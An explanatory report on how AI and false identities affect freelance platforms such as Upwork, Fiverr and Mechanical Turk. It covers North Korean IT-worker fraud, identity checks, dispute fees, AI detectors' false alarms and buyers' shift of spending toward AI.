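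A worker on a rented account also has little account value to lose, so the main deterrent in the previous section's model falls on the owner, whose name is on the payments and any tax records. AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether it could be certain that the people who signed up were the ones doing the work. A spokesperson did not answer directly but said that every contributor must pass identity verification and that the company investigates suspicious accounts.

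### Posing as American in Bangladesh

*'Ghostcrafting AI'* (Rahman and Sultana, 2025) gives the fullest account of why a freelancer might do this. Over eight months between May 2024 and August 2025, Rahman and Sultana interviewed 34 people in Bangladesh who worked or taught in this market and watched classes at centres that train people for it. Twenty-four of the 34 used Upwork and 23 used Fiverr. Their education ranged from primary school only to a master's degree, which two of them held.

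The participants said that clients pay more and behave better when they believe a worker is in the United States or Europe, and that workers teach one another how to look Western. One man said a friend in the United States became "the face of the profile" while he himself did all the work. He said he "started earning way more" than he would have with a Bangladeshi profile.

Pay was one reason. A participant said that clients who learn where he lives may offer $10 for a job worth $50, and 12 of the 34 participants described discrimination in pay or in how clients talked to them. Access was another. One participant recalled that Upwork once did not let people in Bangladesh sign up, and said that many got in by hiding their location. He added that Bangladeshi accounts still often went through extra manual reviews. Workers also have trouble getting paid because neither PayPal nor Stripe operates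 in Bangladesh. They depend on agents who take a cut, and 19 participants complained of losses to currency conversion and hidden charges.

Some participants hid something other than their location. One had been under 18 when he started and, at his trainer's suggestion, worked under his older brother's name. Others broke the rules without hiding anything. A man who moved to Japan to study opened a new account because his old one no longer worked, and the platform suspended both.

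The American profile bears on the open question of whether freelancers in richer countries earn more because they are more skilled. The same person did the work and only the country on the profile changed, so skill could not explain a difference in pay. But he gave no amounts, and he was comparing his earnings with what he thought a Bangladeshi profile would have brought. The researchers do not report how many participants had posed as Westerners, and they recruited partly through training centres, where advice to do this circulates. Participants may also have left out things that made them look bad. One participant's impression that platforms ban South Asians more often came from reading forums, which do not show how many South Asians were never banned.

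Rahman and Sultana treat false profiles as a way of surviving unequal treatment and call such tactics repair practices. Their argument is strongest for people whom a platform shut out entirely, because they had no honest way in. It is weaker where a buyer had a reason to care about location, such as working hours or the law that governs the contract. Freelancers who display their real country also suffer if buyers discover false profiles and start to doubt everyone from the region.

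The study also contains a rare first-hand description of automation that the client may not know about. A transcriber said that she has an automatic captioning service produce the text, then corrects it and sends it to the client. This takes her 20 to 30 minutes instead of two to three hours. According to the study, workers often arrange such shortcuts so that the result looks handmade.

### False locations on Mechanical Turk before ChatGPT

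In the summer of 2018, social scientists who ran surveys on Mechanical Turk began to receive nonsensical answers, and many suspected bots. *After the Bot Scare*, by Moss and Litman, traced the problem to people abroad who were hiding their location. In *The shape of and solutions to the MTurk quality crisis*, Kennedy, Clifford and colleagues (2020) checked the internet addresses of nearly 25,000 respondents to their own surveys, all restricted to the United States. In the summer and autumn of 2018, about 20 percent of respondents had a foreign address or one from a location-masking service. The share had already exceeded 15 percent in April 2015.

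Kennedy and colleagues measured the effect on data quality in an August 2018 survey that paid 576 people $0.75 each. They flagged 96 respondents for masking their location or openly using a foreign address. Five simple checks, such as whether a respondent's age matched the year of birth, caught 2.8 percent of the unflagged respondents, 23.9 percent of those who masked their location and 32 percent of those who openly used a foreign address. Most flagged respondents gave passable answers, but bad answers were about ten times as common among them as among the rest.

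Respondents with masked locations spent 135 seconds on four questions about American politics, compared with 30 seconds for unflagged respondents. Those with masked locations were probably looking up the answers, but they still got fewer right. Keeping them in the sample reduced the effects measured in an experiment by about 13 percent. Four years before ChatGPT, these respondents faced much the same temptation as survey-takers who now paste in a chatbot's reply.

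Where the respondents lived is less certain. Of those who had not masked their address, about 18 percent were in Venezuela and 12 percent in India. *How the Venezuelan economic crisis is undermining social science research about everything* (2018), by the same team in The Monkey Cage, connected this with Venezuela's economic collapse, when inflation was heading towards a million percent a year and a few dollars from abroad were worth a great deal. The timing fits, but the people who hid successfully may have come from elsewhere. Another group of researchers asked them a vocabulary question, and the answers suggested that more than half were from India, which had no such crisis. Kennedy and colleagues call their own evidence on countries suggestive.

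They also warn that their label "fraudulent" covers some Americans who were travelling or who masked their address for privacy. The article on Venezuela was corrected for a similar reason. It had accused an internet forum user of boasting about evading the rules, he denied it, and the authors withdrew the passage and apologized.

Few Indian workers on Mechanical Turk seem to lie about where they live. Only 3 percent of those in a survey co-written by William O'Brochta falsely claimed to live in the United States, according to a summary by PoliSciData. People may under-report this kind of lie, but the true share would have to be many times higher for false claims to be typical.

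### North Korean IT workers

North Korea sends IT workers abroad to get remote jobs under other people's names. The best-documented link to freelance platforms is the case of Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian whom an American court sentenced to five years in prison in February 2026. His website, Upworksell, sold and rented stolen identities to IT workers overseas. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in 'Laptop Farm' Scheme*, the workers used these identities from 2021 to find contracts on freelance platforms based in California and Pennsylvania. Didenko managed as many as 871 identities, and his customers got work at 40 American companies. He also paid people in the United States to keep computers in their homes, known as laptop farms, so that the workers seemed to be in the country.

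Didenko pleaded guilty, so the main facts of his case are more than allegations. CyberScoop reports that he created more than 2,500 accounts on freelance, payment, email and social media sites. The victims include Americans who never hired anyone but whose identities he stole, because much of the income went into official records under their names.

The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses*, from March 2026, estimates that the scheme made nearly $800 million in 2024 and reports that the North Korean government takes most of the workers' wages. That revenue equals a fifth of what buyers spent on Upwork in 2025, but it includes salaries from ordinary remote jobs, and the estimate comes from a government trying to stop the scheme. The Treasury names one team that has done freelance IT work from a town in Laos since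 at least 2023.

In October 2026 the Treasury sanctioned more people, including the leader of a group of workers in Russia. Greig (2026) reports in *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings* that his tasks included monitoring the workers and making sure they met earnings targets. Six other workers on the list had together earned at least $750,000 since 2025, an average of at least $125,000 each.

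The scheme relies on helpers in rich countries. In September 2026 federal agents searched more than 40 homes in Texas and seized 187 laptops and other devices, according to *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026). Prosecutors also charged two Americans with helping North Koreans earn more than $3 million from about 70 companies, but the charges have not yet been tested in court. The FBI says recruiters look for Americans in financial difficulty and offer them small jobs such as hosting a laptop or doing an interview for someone else, so low income is a motive on the American side too.

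### What AI added

The scheme is older than language models, as Anthropic (2025) notes in its account of North Korean workers who used its model, Claude. Until recently, these workers needed years of training before they could take a remote technical job, which limited how many North Korea could send. Anthropic found operators who could not write basic code or professional English without AI, yet passed technical interviews and kept their jobs. It concludes that AI has removed training as a constraint.

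Anthropic could read what these operators asked Claude to do, so it has strong evidence that they depended on Claude. The records are weaker evidence of how many such operators there are or how good their employers thought their work was. The Treasury's $800 million figure is for 2024, so it does not show whether the scheme has grown since.

Later reports support this. The security firm Nisos infiltrated a group that used AI in job interviews, according to Mascellino's *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* (2026). The Treasury accuses one North Korean company of helping workers use AI to get hired. TechRadar's *North Korea expands fraudulent job resumes* (2026) reports that the security firm Huntress has found the applicants moving beyond IT into healthcare, sales and marketing. That shift is consistent with AI supplying skills that the applicants lack.

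Microsoft reported in October 2026 that the group it calls Jasper Sleet, its name for North Korean remote IT workers, uses AI at every stage, but it judged that people still direct the operations, according to IntelFusions' *North Korea's hackers have woven AI into daily operations* (2026). Some employers' checks apparently still need a competent person to pass them. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), a study of a marketplace where AI agents and their owners hire people for small jobs, found four advertisements for identity stand-ins. One offered $60 an hour to a software engineer who would pose as someone else in job interviews and daily team meetings. Nothing connects that advertisement to North Korea.

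### Why state fraud is a different problem

The Bangladeshi with an American profile chose to risk losing the account for a higher income, and he kept what he earned. A North Korean worker has a supervisor, a target and a government that takes most of the pay, and may have had little choice about doing the work. Raising freelance rates in poor countries or fixing their payment systems would give the Bangladeshi less reason to hide his location, but it wouldn't change the North Korean government's need for foreign currency that it can't legally earn.

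Closing accounts is also a weaker deterrent against brokers, because a broker with 871 identities can supply a replacement, whereas a freelancer who loses an account may lose years of ratings. The Record quotes the Justice Department as saying that the scheme would be much harder to run without brokers like Didenko, which suggests that arresting brokers is more effective than suspending profiles one at a time.

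The North Korean schemes also do much more harm. A friend who lends a name knows about it, whereas the identities Didenko supplied were stolen. A client who buys web design from a Bangladeshi using an American name still gets a website, but some North Korean workers have planted malicious software in their employers' systems, copied confidential data or demanded money to keep it private. The United States says the proceeds pay for weapons.

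Yet both kinds of worker may turn to the same sellers. According to the IRS's *Charges and seizures brought in fraud scheme*, from 2024, Didenko believed that only some of his customers were North Korean. Others were presumably ordinary freelancers who wanted to appear to live somewhere with higher pay. A buyer who discovers a false identity usually cannot tell which kind of worker is behind it. American law gives buyers a reason to assume the worker is sanctioned, because the Treasury can fine a company for paying a sanctioned worker even if the company did not know.

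## What platforms do: rules, identity checks and disputes

Platforms can check a freelancer's identity more easily than they can find out how the freelancer produced a piece of work. Upwork, Fiverr and Freelancer.com all verify identities. Upwork and Fiverr let freelancers use AI unless the buyer objects, so a buyer who never mentioned AI has little basis for a complaint if the work is good. Honest freelancers have to spend time or money on most of the checks. In a dispute over a small job, the arbitration fee can matter more than the evidence.

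### Rules on AI use

Upwork set out its basic position on AI in April 2023. Its *Trust and Safety AI Update* (2023) allows freelancers to use any tool, including generative AI, "unless expressly restricted by the client". Freelancers break the rules if they use AI to "substantially bolster" a proposal or their work when the client has restricted it, or when doing so violates someone else's rights. A freelancer who delivers an AI draft without disclosing it to a client who never raised the subject has not broken this rule, even if the client believed that a person wrote it.

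Upwork's later terms may be stricter. Eurofound's *Upwork rolls out AI agent and updates its global TOS* (2025), an entry in the EU agency's database on platform work, covers the terms that took effect on 10 September 2025. Eurofound interprets them as barring workers from presenting AI content as their own original work, "particularly" if the client has banned AI. This leaves unclear whether failing to disclose AI use is a breach when the client has not banned it. Upwork advises freelancers in an undated help text to "always disclose" AI use to clients, but this is a guideline, and the text mentions no penalty.

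Fiverr's undated guidelines permit AI in every category. Freelancers need not list their tools, but a client can ask, before or at the start of an order, for work done without AI. The freelancer must then explain how they intend to work and respect the request. Even if the client doesn't mind AI, a minimum standard applies: "Generic, unmodified, or reused AI output does not meet Fiverr's quality standards." Fiverr's *Community Standards* add that freelancers must customize each order and may not sell the same AI content to several clients. Misrepresenting AI use can lead to a cancelled order, a full refund and permanent suspension.

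The long list of forbidden conduct in Freelancer.com's *User Agreement* (2025), last modified on 5 June, has no item on AI. It does include posting "false, inaccurate, misleading, deceptive" content, which would cover a seller who lies about using AI. The project terms that both sides accept become part of their contract, so a buyer can ban AI in those terms. But the company makes users "solely responsible" for enforcing their rights against each other.

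Sites that sell human data take the opposite position. Mindrift, which pays people to produce and label data for AI companies, forbids AI in its tasks "unless explicitly stated". Its customers, like researchers who run surveys, are paying for human work. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Acceptable Use Policy* also forbids automated completion of tasks and allows the company to withhold money and close accounts, but Xu and Malkin flagged AI use in 84 percent of their Mechanical Turk group.

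| Platform | May freelancers use AI? | Who decides for a given job? | What must they disclose? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upwork | Yes, by default | The buyer | Upwork advises disclosing all AI use; its terms forbid misrepresentation | A warning, a restriction or a permanent block |
| Fiverr | Yes, if they refine the output | The buyer, within Fiverr's quality rules | How they will work, if the buyer asks for no AI | Cancelled order, full refund, permanent suspension |
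| Freelancer.com | The list of forbidden conduct does not mention AI | The project terms | Nothing specific to AI, but they may not mislead | None specific to AI |
| Mindrift | No, unless the task allows it | The site | Not relevant, since use itself is the breach | Breach of the user agreement |

### Identity checks

Upwork may ask freelancers to verify their identity when they join, apply for jobs open only to people in the United States, return from a suspension or show signs of a mismatch. It repeats the check periodically. Freelancers upload a government document and may have to join a short video call or take a photo, so Upwork can compare their face with the document and the profile picture. The call does not test English, according to Upwork's *Visual verification*. Most people pass within minutes.

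Freelancers who don't respond within seven days cannot apply for jobs, accept offers or withdraw money they have earned. Upwork deletes their open proposals and keeps the application fees. In serious cases it may return funds to clients. A freelancer who spends a week in hospital can therefore come back to a frozen account without having done anything wrong.

Some honest people will also struggle to provide matching documents. The name must be the same on the identity document, the payment account and the tax forms, and the country on the identity document must match the profile. Someone who has moved abroad and has only a passport from home may fail the country check even if their profile is accurate. Upwork does accept documents for refugees and asylum seekers. Its outside verification provider keeps images of identity documents for up to a year and selfies for up to three years.

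Freelancer.com may ask a freelancer for a photo of themselves holding their identity document and a sign with a code. It can also require a video interview to check their background and skills, which comes closer to testing whether they could do the work. But it does not have to interview everyone, and the agreement gives no figures on how many people it interviews.

These checks establish that the right person was in front of the camera for a few minutes. They do much less to stop people renting accounts, because the registered owner can pass the check and then hand the account back to the person doing the work. Repeated checks make this less convenient because the owner has to be available each time. Sharing an account does not always break the rules. Freelancer.com lets 16- and 17-year-olds use an adult's account with the owner's permission, so the Bangladeshi freelancer who started out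 under his older brother's name might not have broken any rule there.

### Application fees and screening

On Upwork, each Connect costs $0.15, according to Upwork's *About Connects*, so the typical application fee of $1.35 in the Ahmed study is nine Connects. The fee discourages people from sending hundreds of careless proposals, which now cost almost nothing to write. Applying pays only if

P × profit > fee

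where P is the chance of winning the job. On a job with a profit of $100, P must be above 1.35 percent. Someone who sends AI-written letters to every vacancy and wins one job in 500 would earn 20 cents per application and lose $1.15 after the fee, so the fee stops them.

The same fee can deter an honest newcomer. In the Ahmed experiment, buyers replied to 3.41 percent of full-price applications from novices and 5.26 percent of those from experienced profiles. If one reply in three led to a job, a novice's chance of getting the job would be 1.14 percent and an experienced freelancer's 1.75 percent. Only the experienced freelancer would find it worth applying, though the profiles differed in their records alone. The fee selects people who expect to win, whether or not they are honest or skilled, so a cheat with good ratings passes easily.

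Upwork added a rule in 2025 against "ghost jobs", which buyers post without meaning to hire anyone. It warns and then blocks buyers who repeatedly close jobs without hiring. Applicants to any jobs still open when Upwork blocks the buyer get their Connects back, Upwork (2026) reports. Upwork apparently gives no refund for applications to jobs the buyer had already closed. Some newcomers must buy Connects or a membership before applying to any job, even one a buyer has invited them to.

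Freelancers can pay 35 Connects, or $5.25, for a badge showing that Upwork has verified their identity. That is more than an hour's pay for someone with an outside wage of $4 and about eight minutes' pay at $40. Upwork's report for 2025 describes the badge as a visible sign of trust "from day one", but according to its help text on identity checks, the badge appears only after the freelancer accepts a first contract. If the help text is right, the badge cannot help a newcomer win that first contract, which is when it is most needed.

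Freelancer.com instead requires sellers to hold a minimum balance in their account before they can bid, and it may raise that minimum for sellers it considers risky and for entire regions. A $20 deposit, for example, would tie up five hours' pay for a freelancer with an outside wage of $4 an hour. An honest freelancer in a "higher-risk" region would have to deposit more because of where they live, whatever their own record.

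Buyers on Upwork can have its assistant, Uma, review proposals and summarize interviews. Eurofound reports that many users find Uma's help generic. An automated reviewer may put honest freelancers at a disadvantage by rewarding the tailoring that AI now supplies on request. Upwork requires its moderation models to be at least 90 percent accurate for minor actions and 95 percent for permanent blocks, but those thresholds apply to screening job posts, and Upwork gives no accuracy threshold for Uma's assessments of applicants.

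Upwork also bans unapproved automation, including browser extensions that act on its pages. According to Upwork's *Use bots and other automation properly*, even ordinary tools, such as one that refreshes a page every minute, can trigger a warning or a block because their activity looks like data scraping. Freelancers who use such a tool again face another suspension, even if the tool is harmless.

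### Work logs

Hourly contracts provide the best record of how a freelancer worked. Upwork says it guarantees hourly pay only for time logged in its desktop app, not for hours entered by hand. The data can include snapshots that buyers can look through, activity logs, keystrokes and optional webcam pictures, according to the privacy company DeleteMe. If a buyer suspects that a chatbot wrote a report, a log showing six hours of drafting and rewriting is strong evidence in the writer's favor.

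In return, the freelancer accepts close surveillance and loses the guarantee for work done away from the screen. An illustrator who sketches on paper has to enter those hours by hand. AI use can also go unlogged, since a freelancer can read a chatbot's answer on a phone and type it out. Fixed-price contracts have no such log.

### Account closures and appeals

Upwork reported that it suspended 184,914 accounts and received 22,528 appeals in 2024. It approved 4,054 of the 9,894 appeals against permanent suspensions, or 41 percent. It also approved 10,790 appeals against temporary suspensions, but in about 96 percent of those cases the user had done what Upwork asked, such as completing a check. Upwork changed its decision in the other 4 percent, roughly 430 cases.

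Together, these come to about 4,500 reversals, or 2.4 percent of all suspensions. The true error rate could be higher, because some people who lost an account unfairly never appealed. It could also be lower, because Upwork sometimes reverses a reasonable decision after receiving new information. The figures cover every kind of violation by buyers and freelancers, and Upwork does not break them down by country or show how many concerned AI.

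Appeals rose fivefold to 110,487 in 2025, and Upwork approved 32,980 of them, or 30 percent. Upwork added an appeal form to users' accounts that year. Users previously had to file a support ticket, so the rise is poor evidence that mistakes became five times as common. Staff review every appeal, and half of the decisions took eight hours or less.

A quick review does little for a freelancer whose appeals keep failing. In a Change.org petition titled *Upwork*, one freelancer reports passing an identity check on 9 June 2024 and permanently losing access to the account two days later because Upwork said it could not verify the owner's identity. The freelancer counts seven failed appeals by April 2026. Nobody has confirmed the story, and Upwork may have had reasons that the petition leaves out.

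Bad ratings can also end a freelancer's career on the platform without a suspension. Upwork may bar freelancers with repeated bad reviews from new contracts, with no appeal for six months, according to its *How we use client feedback to maintain marketplace quality*. A few buyers who wrongly suspect a freelancer of using AI and leave bad reviews could therefore do lasting harm.

### A dispute over suspected AI work

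Suppose the Texas shop owner has deposited $200 for the 300 Spanish product descriptions and suspects that the translator used AI. If the contract forbids AI, using it is a breach. Otherwise, Upwork's default allows any tool, and the owner has to show that the translations are poor. A list of errors from someone who reads Spanish is much more useful than an impression that the text sounds like ChatGPT.

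The money is still on deposit, so the owner refuses to release it and asks for changes. If the translator insists that the work is finished, the translator files the dispute. According to Upwork's *How to respond if a freelancer files a payment dispute*, the owner then has five calendar days to reply, or Upwork pays the translator. The owner gets one chance to explain the objection and attach documents, and cannot edit the response afterwards.

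Upwork staff read both sides' accounts of a dispute and propose a non-binding settlement, usually within two days. If either side rejects it or does not answer within two days, the free part of the process ends. Both sides then have seven days to agree to arbitration and pay for it. The arbitrator is an outside company called Brief, whose decision is final. Upwork suspends anyone who does not comply.

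What happens to the $200 depends on who pays the fee, as Upwork explains.

| Who pays for arbitration | Who gets the $200 |
|---|---|
| Neither | The buyer |
| Only the translator | The translator |
| Only the buyer | The buyer |
| Both | Whoever the arbitrator chooses, or a split |

Upwork emails the buyer and freelancer the price of arbitration. In 2020 it was $875, of which each side paid $291 and Upwork paid the rest, according to rules quoted in a forum post by Will L (2020). Upwork has since changed arbitrators and now contributes only to disputes over contracts worth more than $20,000, so the shares may be different today.

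The translator would lose $91 by paying the $291 arbitration fee, even if the owner stayed out and the translator got the whole $200. If the owner also paid and the odds were even, arbitration would be worthwhile only for a job worth more than $582. The owner can therefore reject the settlement, decline arbitration and expect to get the money back, even if Upwork's staff had sided with the translator. The same is true for any fee above $200. For a translator with an outside wage of $4 an hour, $291 is also 73 hours' pay, so fighting on principle is much harder than for one who can earn $40 an hour.

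But the translator gets the deposit if the owner ignores either the delivery or the dispute for too long. According to Upwork's *Resolving issues with a contract*, a buyer who has already released the money has up to 365 days to ask for a refund, but the freelancer can refuse. If the contract was fixed-price, the buyer can then open a dispute, which starts with mediation. If neither side then pays for arbitration, the case closes and the freelancer keeps the money. On hourly contracts, buyers have from Monday to Friday to contest the previous week's hours.

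Buyers have little recourse outside this process. Upwork's terms ban them from asking a bank to reverse the charge, according to ConductAtlas' *Upwork Terms of Service*, an automated summary dated 20 July 2026 that no person has checked.

Fiverr itself judges complaints about AI. It considers whether the client made their wishes clear at the start, whether the work is accurate and tailored to the order, whether the freelancer added real effort, and whether both sides communicated professionally. A translator on Fiverr risks losing their account as well as the fee. The guidelines do not list detector scores as a factor, and clients are at a disadvantage if they do not mention AI until after delivery.

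In its reports for 2024 and 2025, Upwork counts suspensions, reports from users and appeals, but not payment disputes, refunds or complaints about AI-made work. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how often buyers accuse freelancers of hidden AI use, how often those accusations are correct or who usually gets the disputed money.

### How AI detectors work and fail

A buyer with no record of the work may turn to an AI detector, software that estimates whether AI made a text or image. Many early detectors for text measured how predictable the words were. A language model assigns each word a probability, given the words before it, and the detector combines these into a score called perplexity:

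perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

A text's perplexity is 2 if the model gave every word a probability of one half, and 10 if it gave every word one tenth. Language models tend to choose likely words, so low perplexity suggests that AI wrote the text.

But people also write predictable sentences, especially in a second language. In 2023 Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays from TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers, and on essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly labelled 61 percent of the TOEFL essays as AI-written but were nearly always right about the American ones. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, false alarms fell sharply, so second-language writers who used AI this way were less likely to be flagged than those who wrote without it.

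Newer detectors are trained on large collections of human and AI text, and learn many patterns besides predictability. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested three commercial detectors and a free one. The commercial detectors did better, and the best, Pangram, could catch nearly all the AI text while keeping false alarms at or below 0.5 percent. The 61 percent figure is therefore out of date for the best products, though a free detector may be much less accurate. Neither study tested work that freelancers had delivered to clients, in which a person may have partly rewritten an AI draft.

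Even a small false-alarm rate matters when most of the people being checked are honest. Suppose 1,000 freelancers have contracts that forbid AI, 100 of them use it anyway, and a detector catches 90 of those 100. The number of false accusations depends on how often the detector flags the 900 who didn't use AI.

| False-alarm rate | AI users caught | Honest freelancers accused | Share of the accused who are honest |
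|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 90 | 4 or 5 | 5% |
| 5% | 90 | 45 | 33% |
| 61% | 90 | 549 | 86% |

The share of the accused who are innocent also grows when cheating is rarer. If only 20 of the 1,000 used AI, the detector with a 0.5 percent false-alarm rate would catch 18 of them and accuse about five honest freelancers, so more than a fifth of the accused would be innocent. If false alarms are more common for second-language writers, the wrongly accused will come disproportionately from countries where few people grow up speaking English.

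Detectors also miss AI text, as when two of them classified the fabricated Wired article as human work. Even a correct result may not resolve a dispute, because on Upwork or Fiverr proof that AI wrote part of a text is proof of a breach only if the buyer had ruled AI out. A drafting history is also more reliable than a detector for showing whether a draft was corrected.

*Acceptable Uses of AI*, a policy of the ghostwriting site The Urban Writers, rules out revisions based on detector results or mere suspicion. Instead, the company's staff review the case and send the customer a report. This protects writers from detector errors, but customers have to trust a review by the company that sold them the text.

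### Platforms' stake in AI

Upwork earns money from freelancers' work and applications, sells them AI tools, and decides what counts as misuse. Its paid membership includes unlimited use of Uma, and each proposal uses up Connects whether or not it succeeds. A beta programme from July 2026 lets freelancers connect outside AI agents to their accounts. According to ConductAtlas' *Upwork Privacy Policy*, these agents can draft proposals, which must carry a label disclosing the AI. The agents' submissions use up Connects even if the freelancer then declines to confirm the draft.

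Upwork's ban on unapproved automation also favors its paid membership. The help page that warns freelancers against using extensions for job alerts recommends the alerts included in that membership. Upwork has sound reasons to stop programs from scraping its site, but freelancers who want to hear about new jobs quickly end up having to pay Upwork.

Fiverr sells freelancers a model trained on their own work for $25 a month, according to Digital Watch's *New Fiverr AI model offers creative control to freelancers*. Freelancers own what it produces and set the price. Clients can choose automated work or a mix of automated and human work, so the automation isn't hidden from them. But Fiverr profits from automated work while its staff decide whether other freelancers put enough effort into AI-assisted orders.

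Platforms may also want to use freelancers' work to train AI. Terms.Law's *Upwork AI Privacy Update 2026 Corporate Clients* (2025) describes terms from 5 January 2026 under which Upwork uses delivered work to train AI only for the users concerned, and only if both sides of the contract agree. ConductAtlas' summary of the July terms describes a broader, permanent licence to use content to improve Upwork's AI models unless the user opts out. The summary may have omitted a limit, or Upwork may have changed the terms in between.

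The platforms have a reasonable defence. They argue that AI is a tool like any other, that buyers and freelancers should settle its use between themselves, and that the quality of the work matters most. Upwork also says that it depends on trust, and its *Building the World's Most Trusted Work Marketplace* describes hundreds of staff who work on it. According to Upwork's transparency report, offers from malicious buyers fell by more than 91 percent over 2025, and proposals from "bad-actor" freelancers fell by 82 percent. Upwork defines these categories itself and gives no underlying counts for the two declines, and neither measures hidden AI use. Upwork's research institute has also concluded that AI agents struggle with real tasks and need close human oversight, a finding that does not help the company promote Uma.

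Upwork's finances support part of this defence. The average active buyer spends $5,418 a year, and Upwork keeps about a fifth of that, or $1,100. Its share of a $200 job is about $41. If a bad experience with hidden AI work made a buyer more than about 4 percentage points more likely to leave for a year, Upwork would lose more than it earned on the job. So it has a strong reason to stop work that buyers notice is bad, but much less reason to look for AI use they never notice, which brings in the same fee and doesn't drive them away.

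## What buyers do

Many firms now buy less freelance work and spend more on AI, though spending records cannot show how much of the work AI replaced. Buyers who keep hiring almost never forbid AI in their job posts, so freelancers have to guess what they want. Some protect themselves by rehiring freelancers they know or by rejecting all applicants from certain countries, which shuts out many honest workers.

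### Doing the job with AI

A buyer can use AI instead of hiring a freelancer. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) compares what people do with ChatGPT to what buyers post on Upwork. The researchers, who work for OpenAI and Upwork, sorted more than 36,000 ChatGPT conversations into Upwork's job categories. Content writing made up 14.5 percent of the conversations but only 1.3 percent of Upwork posts in the first half of 2026, down from 1.8 percent of posts a year earlier. Video and animation made up 1 percent of conversations and 10 percent of posts, and its share of posts grew.

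The researchers then checked whether, across 63 categories of work, those where people often use ChatGPT lost share on Upwork between early 2023 and late 2025. The results fit simple substitution in 43 categories. Another 14 lost share although people seldom used ChatGPT for them, and six gained share although people used it a lot. Over the latest year, web development lost about 2 percentage points of Upwork's posts, more than any other category, but made up less than half a percent of ChatGPT conversations. People who build websites with AI probably use dedicated coding tools, which the ChatGPT sample would miss. The sample also includes personal conversations, such as requests to reword a message to a landlord, that don't replace freelance work.

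In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Ryan Stevens of Ramp, a corporate card and bill payment company, tracked spending by firms that had bought from freelance marketplaces such as Upwork, Fiverr or Toptal in each of the first two quarters of 2022. Between late 2021 and the third quarter of 2025, the marketplaces' share of spending fell from 0.66 to 0.14 percent, while the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85 percent. More than half of the firms that used the marketplaces in the second quarter of 2022 spent nothing on them three years later.

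Stevens used difference-in-differences to estimate how much AI spending replaced each dollar of freelance work. Among the firms that had relied most on marketplaces, each $1 drop in freelance spending was associated with a 3-cent rise in AI spending. Among firms that had relied on them somewhat less, the rise was 30 cents. He concludes that AI cuts costs by a factor of 20 to 25, but 3 cents would imply a factor of 33 and 30 cents a factor of about 3.

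In total, AI's share of spending rose by 2.85 points while the marketplaces' share fell by 0.52, or about $5.50 more for AI for every $1 less for freelancers. Most of the AI money therefore cannot have come out of freelance budgets. The 3-cent estimate is much lower because it counts only the AI spending of heavy marketplace users beyond that of light users. Neither figure shows how much AI spending replaced freelance work.

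Some firms would have stopped buying anyway. A firm that ordered a website in 2022 may not need another in 2025, and the heaviest users seem to have been cutting back before ChatGPT's release, though the later fall was much larger. The records leave out AI from Google and Microsoft, the time employees spend writing prompts and checking results, and direct payments to freelancers. A firm that finds a designer on Upwork and later pays her by bank transfer looks the same in these data as one that replaced her with ChatGPT. The data do not include freelancers' countries, so they cannot show where the lost income would have gone.

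Employees may have taken over some of the work. Companies that invested heavily in AI had 10.2 percent more staff two years after adopting it, according to Ramp's *2026 Summer Business Spending Report* (2026). TechInformed reports that the data covered 21,559 American firms and that light users of AI showed no significant change. Growing companies may buy more AI, so this does not prove that AI created the jobs. But it is consistent with the explanation in Ramp's *AI's first substitution* that firms cut freelancers before employees. Firms can let a freelance contract lapse without severance pay, and freelance work already comes in well-defined tasks that a language model can do one at a time.

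### Bargaining over repairs

Buyers can also use AI to push prices down, as Hasan's interviewees in Bangladesh described. A buyer who has an AI draft can offer to pay a freelancer only to fix it.

Jobs correcting AI work are becoming more common. Freelancer.com had 10,760 such posts between August 2025 and June 2026, up 87 percent, according to internal data it gave the Guardian, reported in Search Engine Journal's *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says*. Upwork reported a 70 percent rise over a year. Graphic design was the most common category on Freelancer.com, followed by video editing, proofreading and content writing.

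The Freelancer.com figure is about 32 posts a day. The site received roughly 1,900 posts a day in 2023 and early 2024, so repair jobs probably still make up less than 2 percent of the total. The count relies on phrases such as "AI error", so it could include jobs fixing a faulty chatbot. It leaves out posts that ask for an edit without mentioning that AI wrote the draft.

The buyer usually proposes the price of a repair, often without knowing how long it will take. Todd Van Linda, an illustrator in Florida, told the Guardian that a client offered him about $500 to fix 13 to 15 AI illustrations for a children's book, expecting each to take 15 minutes. He turned the job down. At that pace, 14 pictures would have taken three and a half hours and paid about $143 an hour, more than twice his rate of $65. But Nathan McConnell, a multimedia editor, said he spent two to three hours on each card of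 an AI-made tarot deck whose figures had extra fingers. At two hours a picture, Van Linda would have earned about $18 an hour.

A freelancer who could earn only $4 an hour elsewhere might well accept a low price for repairing AI-generated work. The buyer names the first price, but whether it holds depends on what everyone who sees the post could earn elsewhere, and the average project on Freelancer.com attracted 54 bids in 2025. Low repair prices can therefore last even if they would pay for only a fraction of the hours at American rates. A fixed price also leaves the freelancer with the cost of a bad estimate, which the buyer would bear under an hourly contract.

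Freelancers disagree about how long this work will last. Kym Dunbar, an Australian writer and editor, expects much of the work of making AI text sound human to disappear within five to ten years. Van Linda has stopped taking repair jobs and says clients disappointed by AI have since come to him for hand-drawn pictures.

### What job posts leave out

Buyers can forbid AI in a job post, but hardly any do. Zhu and colleagues found that only 135 of the 959,591 jobs posted on Freelancer.com between ChatGPT's release and 21 April 2024 forbade AI, or about one in 7,100. Nobody seems to have published a newer count.

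The true number is certainly higher, because the researchers searched only for "no", "none" or "not use" followed by the name of an AI tool or a related term. They would have missed a buyer who wrote "human writers only" or "we check everything with a detector". Even if other wordings were 50 times as common, fewer than 1 percent of posts would have forbidden AI.

Far more buyers seem to object to AI than say so in their job posts. In a survey by Hwang and colleagues, 14 percent of the clients who answered a question about AI use discouraged it entirely. Judging by the percentages, only 64 of the 145 clients answered and nine of them objected, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 25 percent. Some buyers may state their wishes in later messages, but freelancers said that clients who raised AI before signing a contract usually gave only a general sense of whether they liked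 it.

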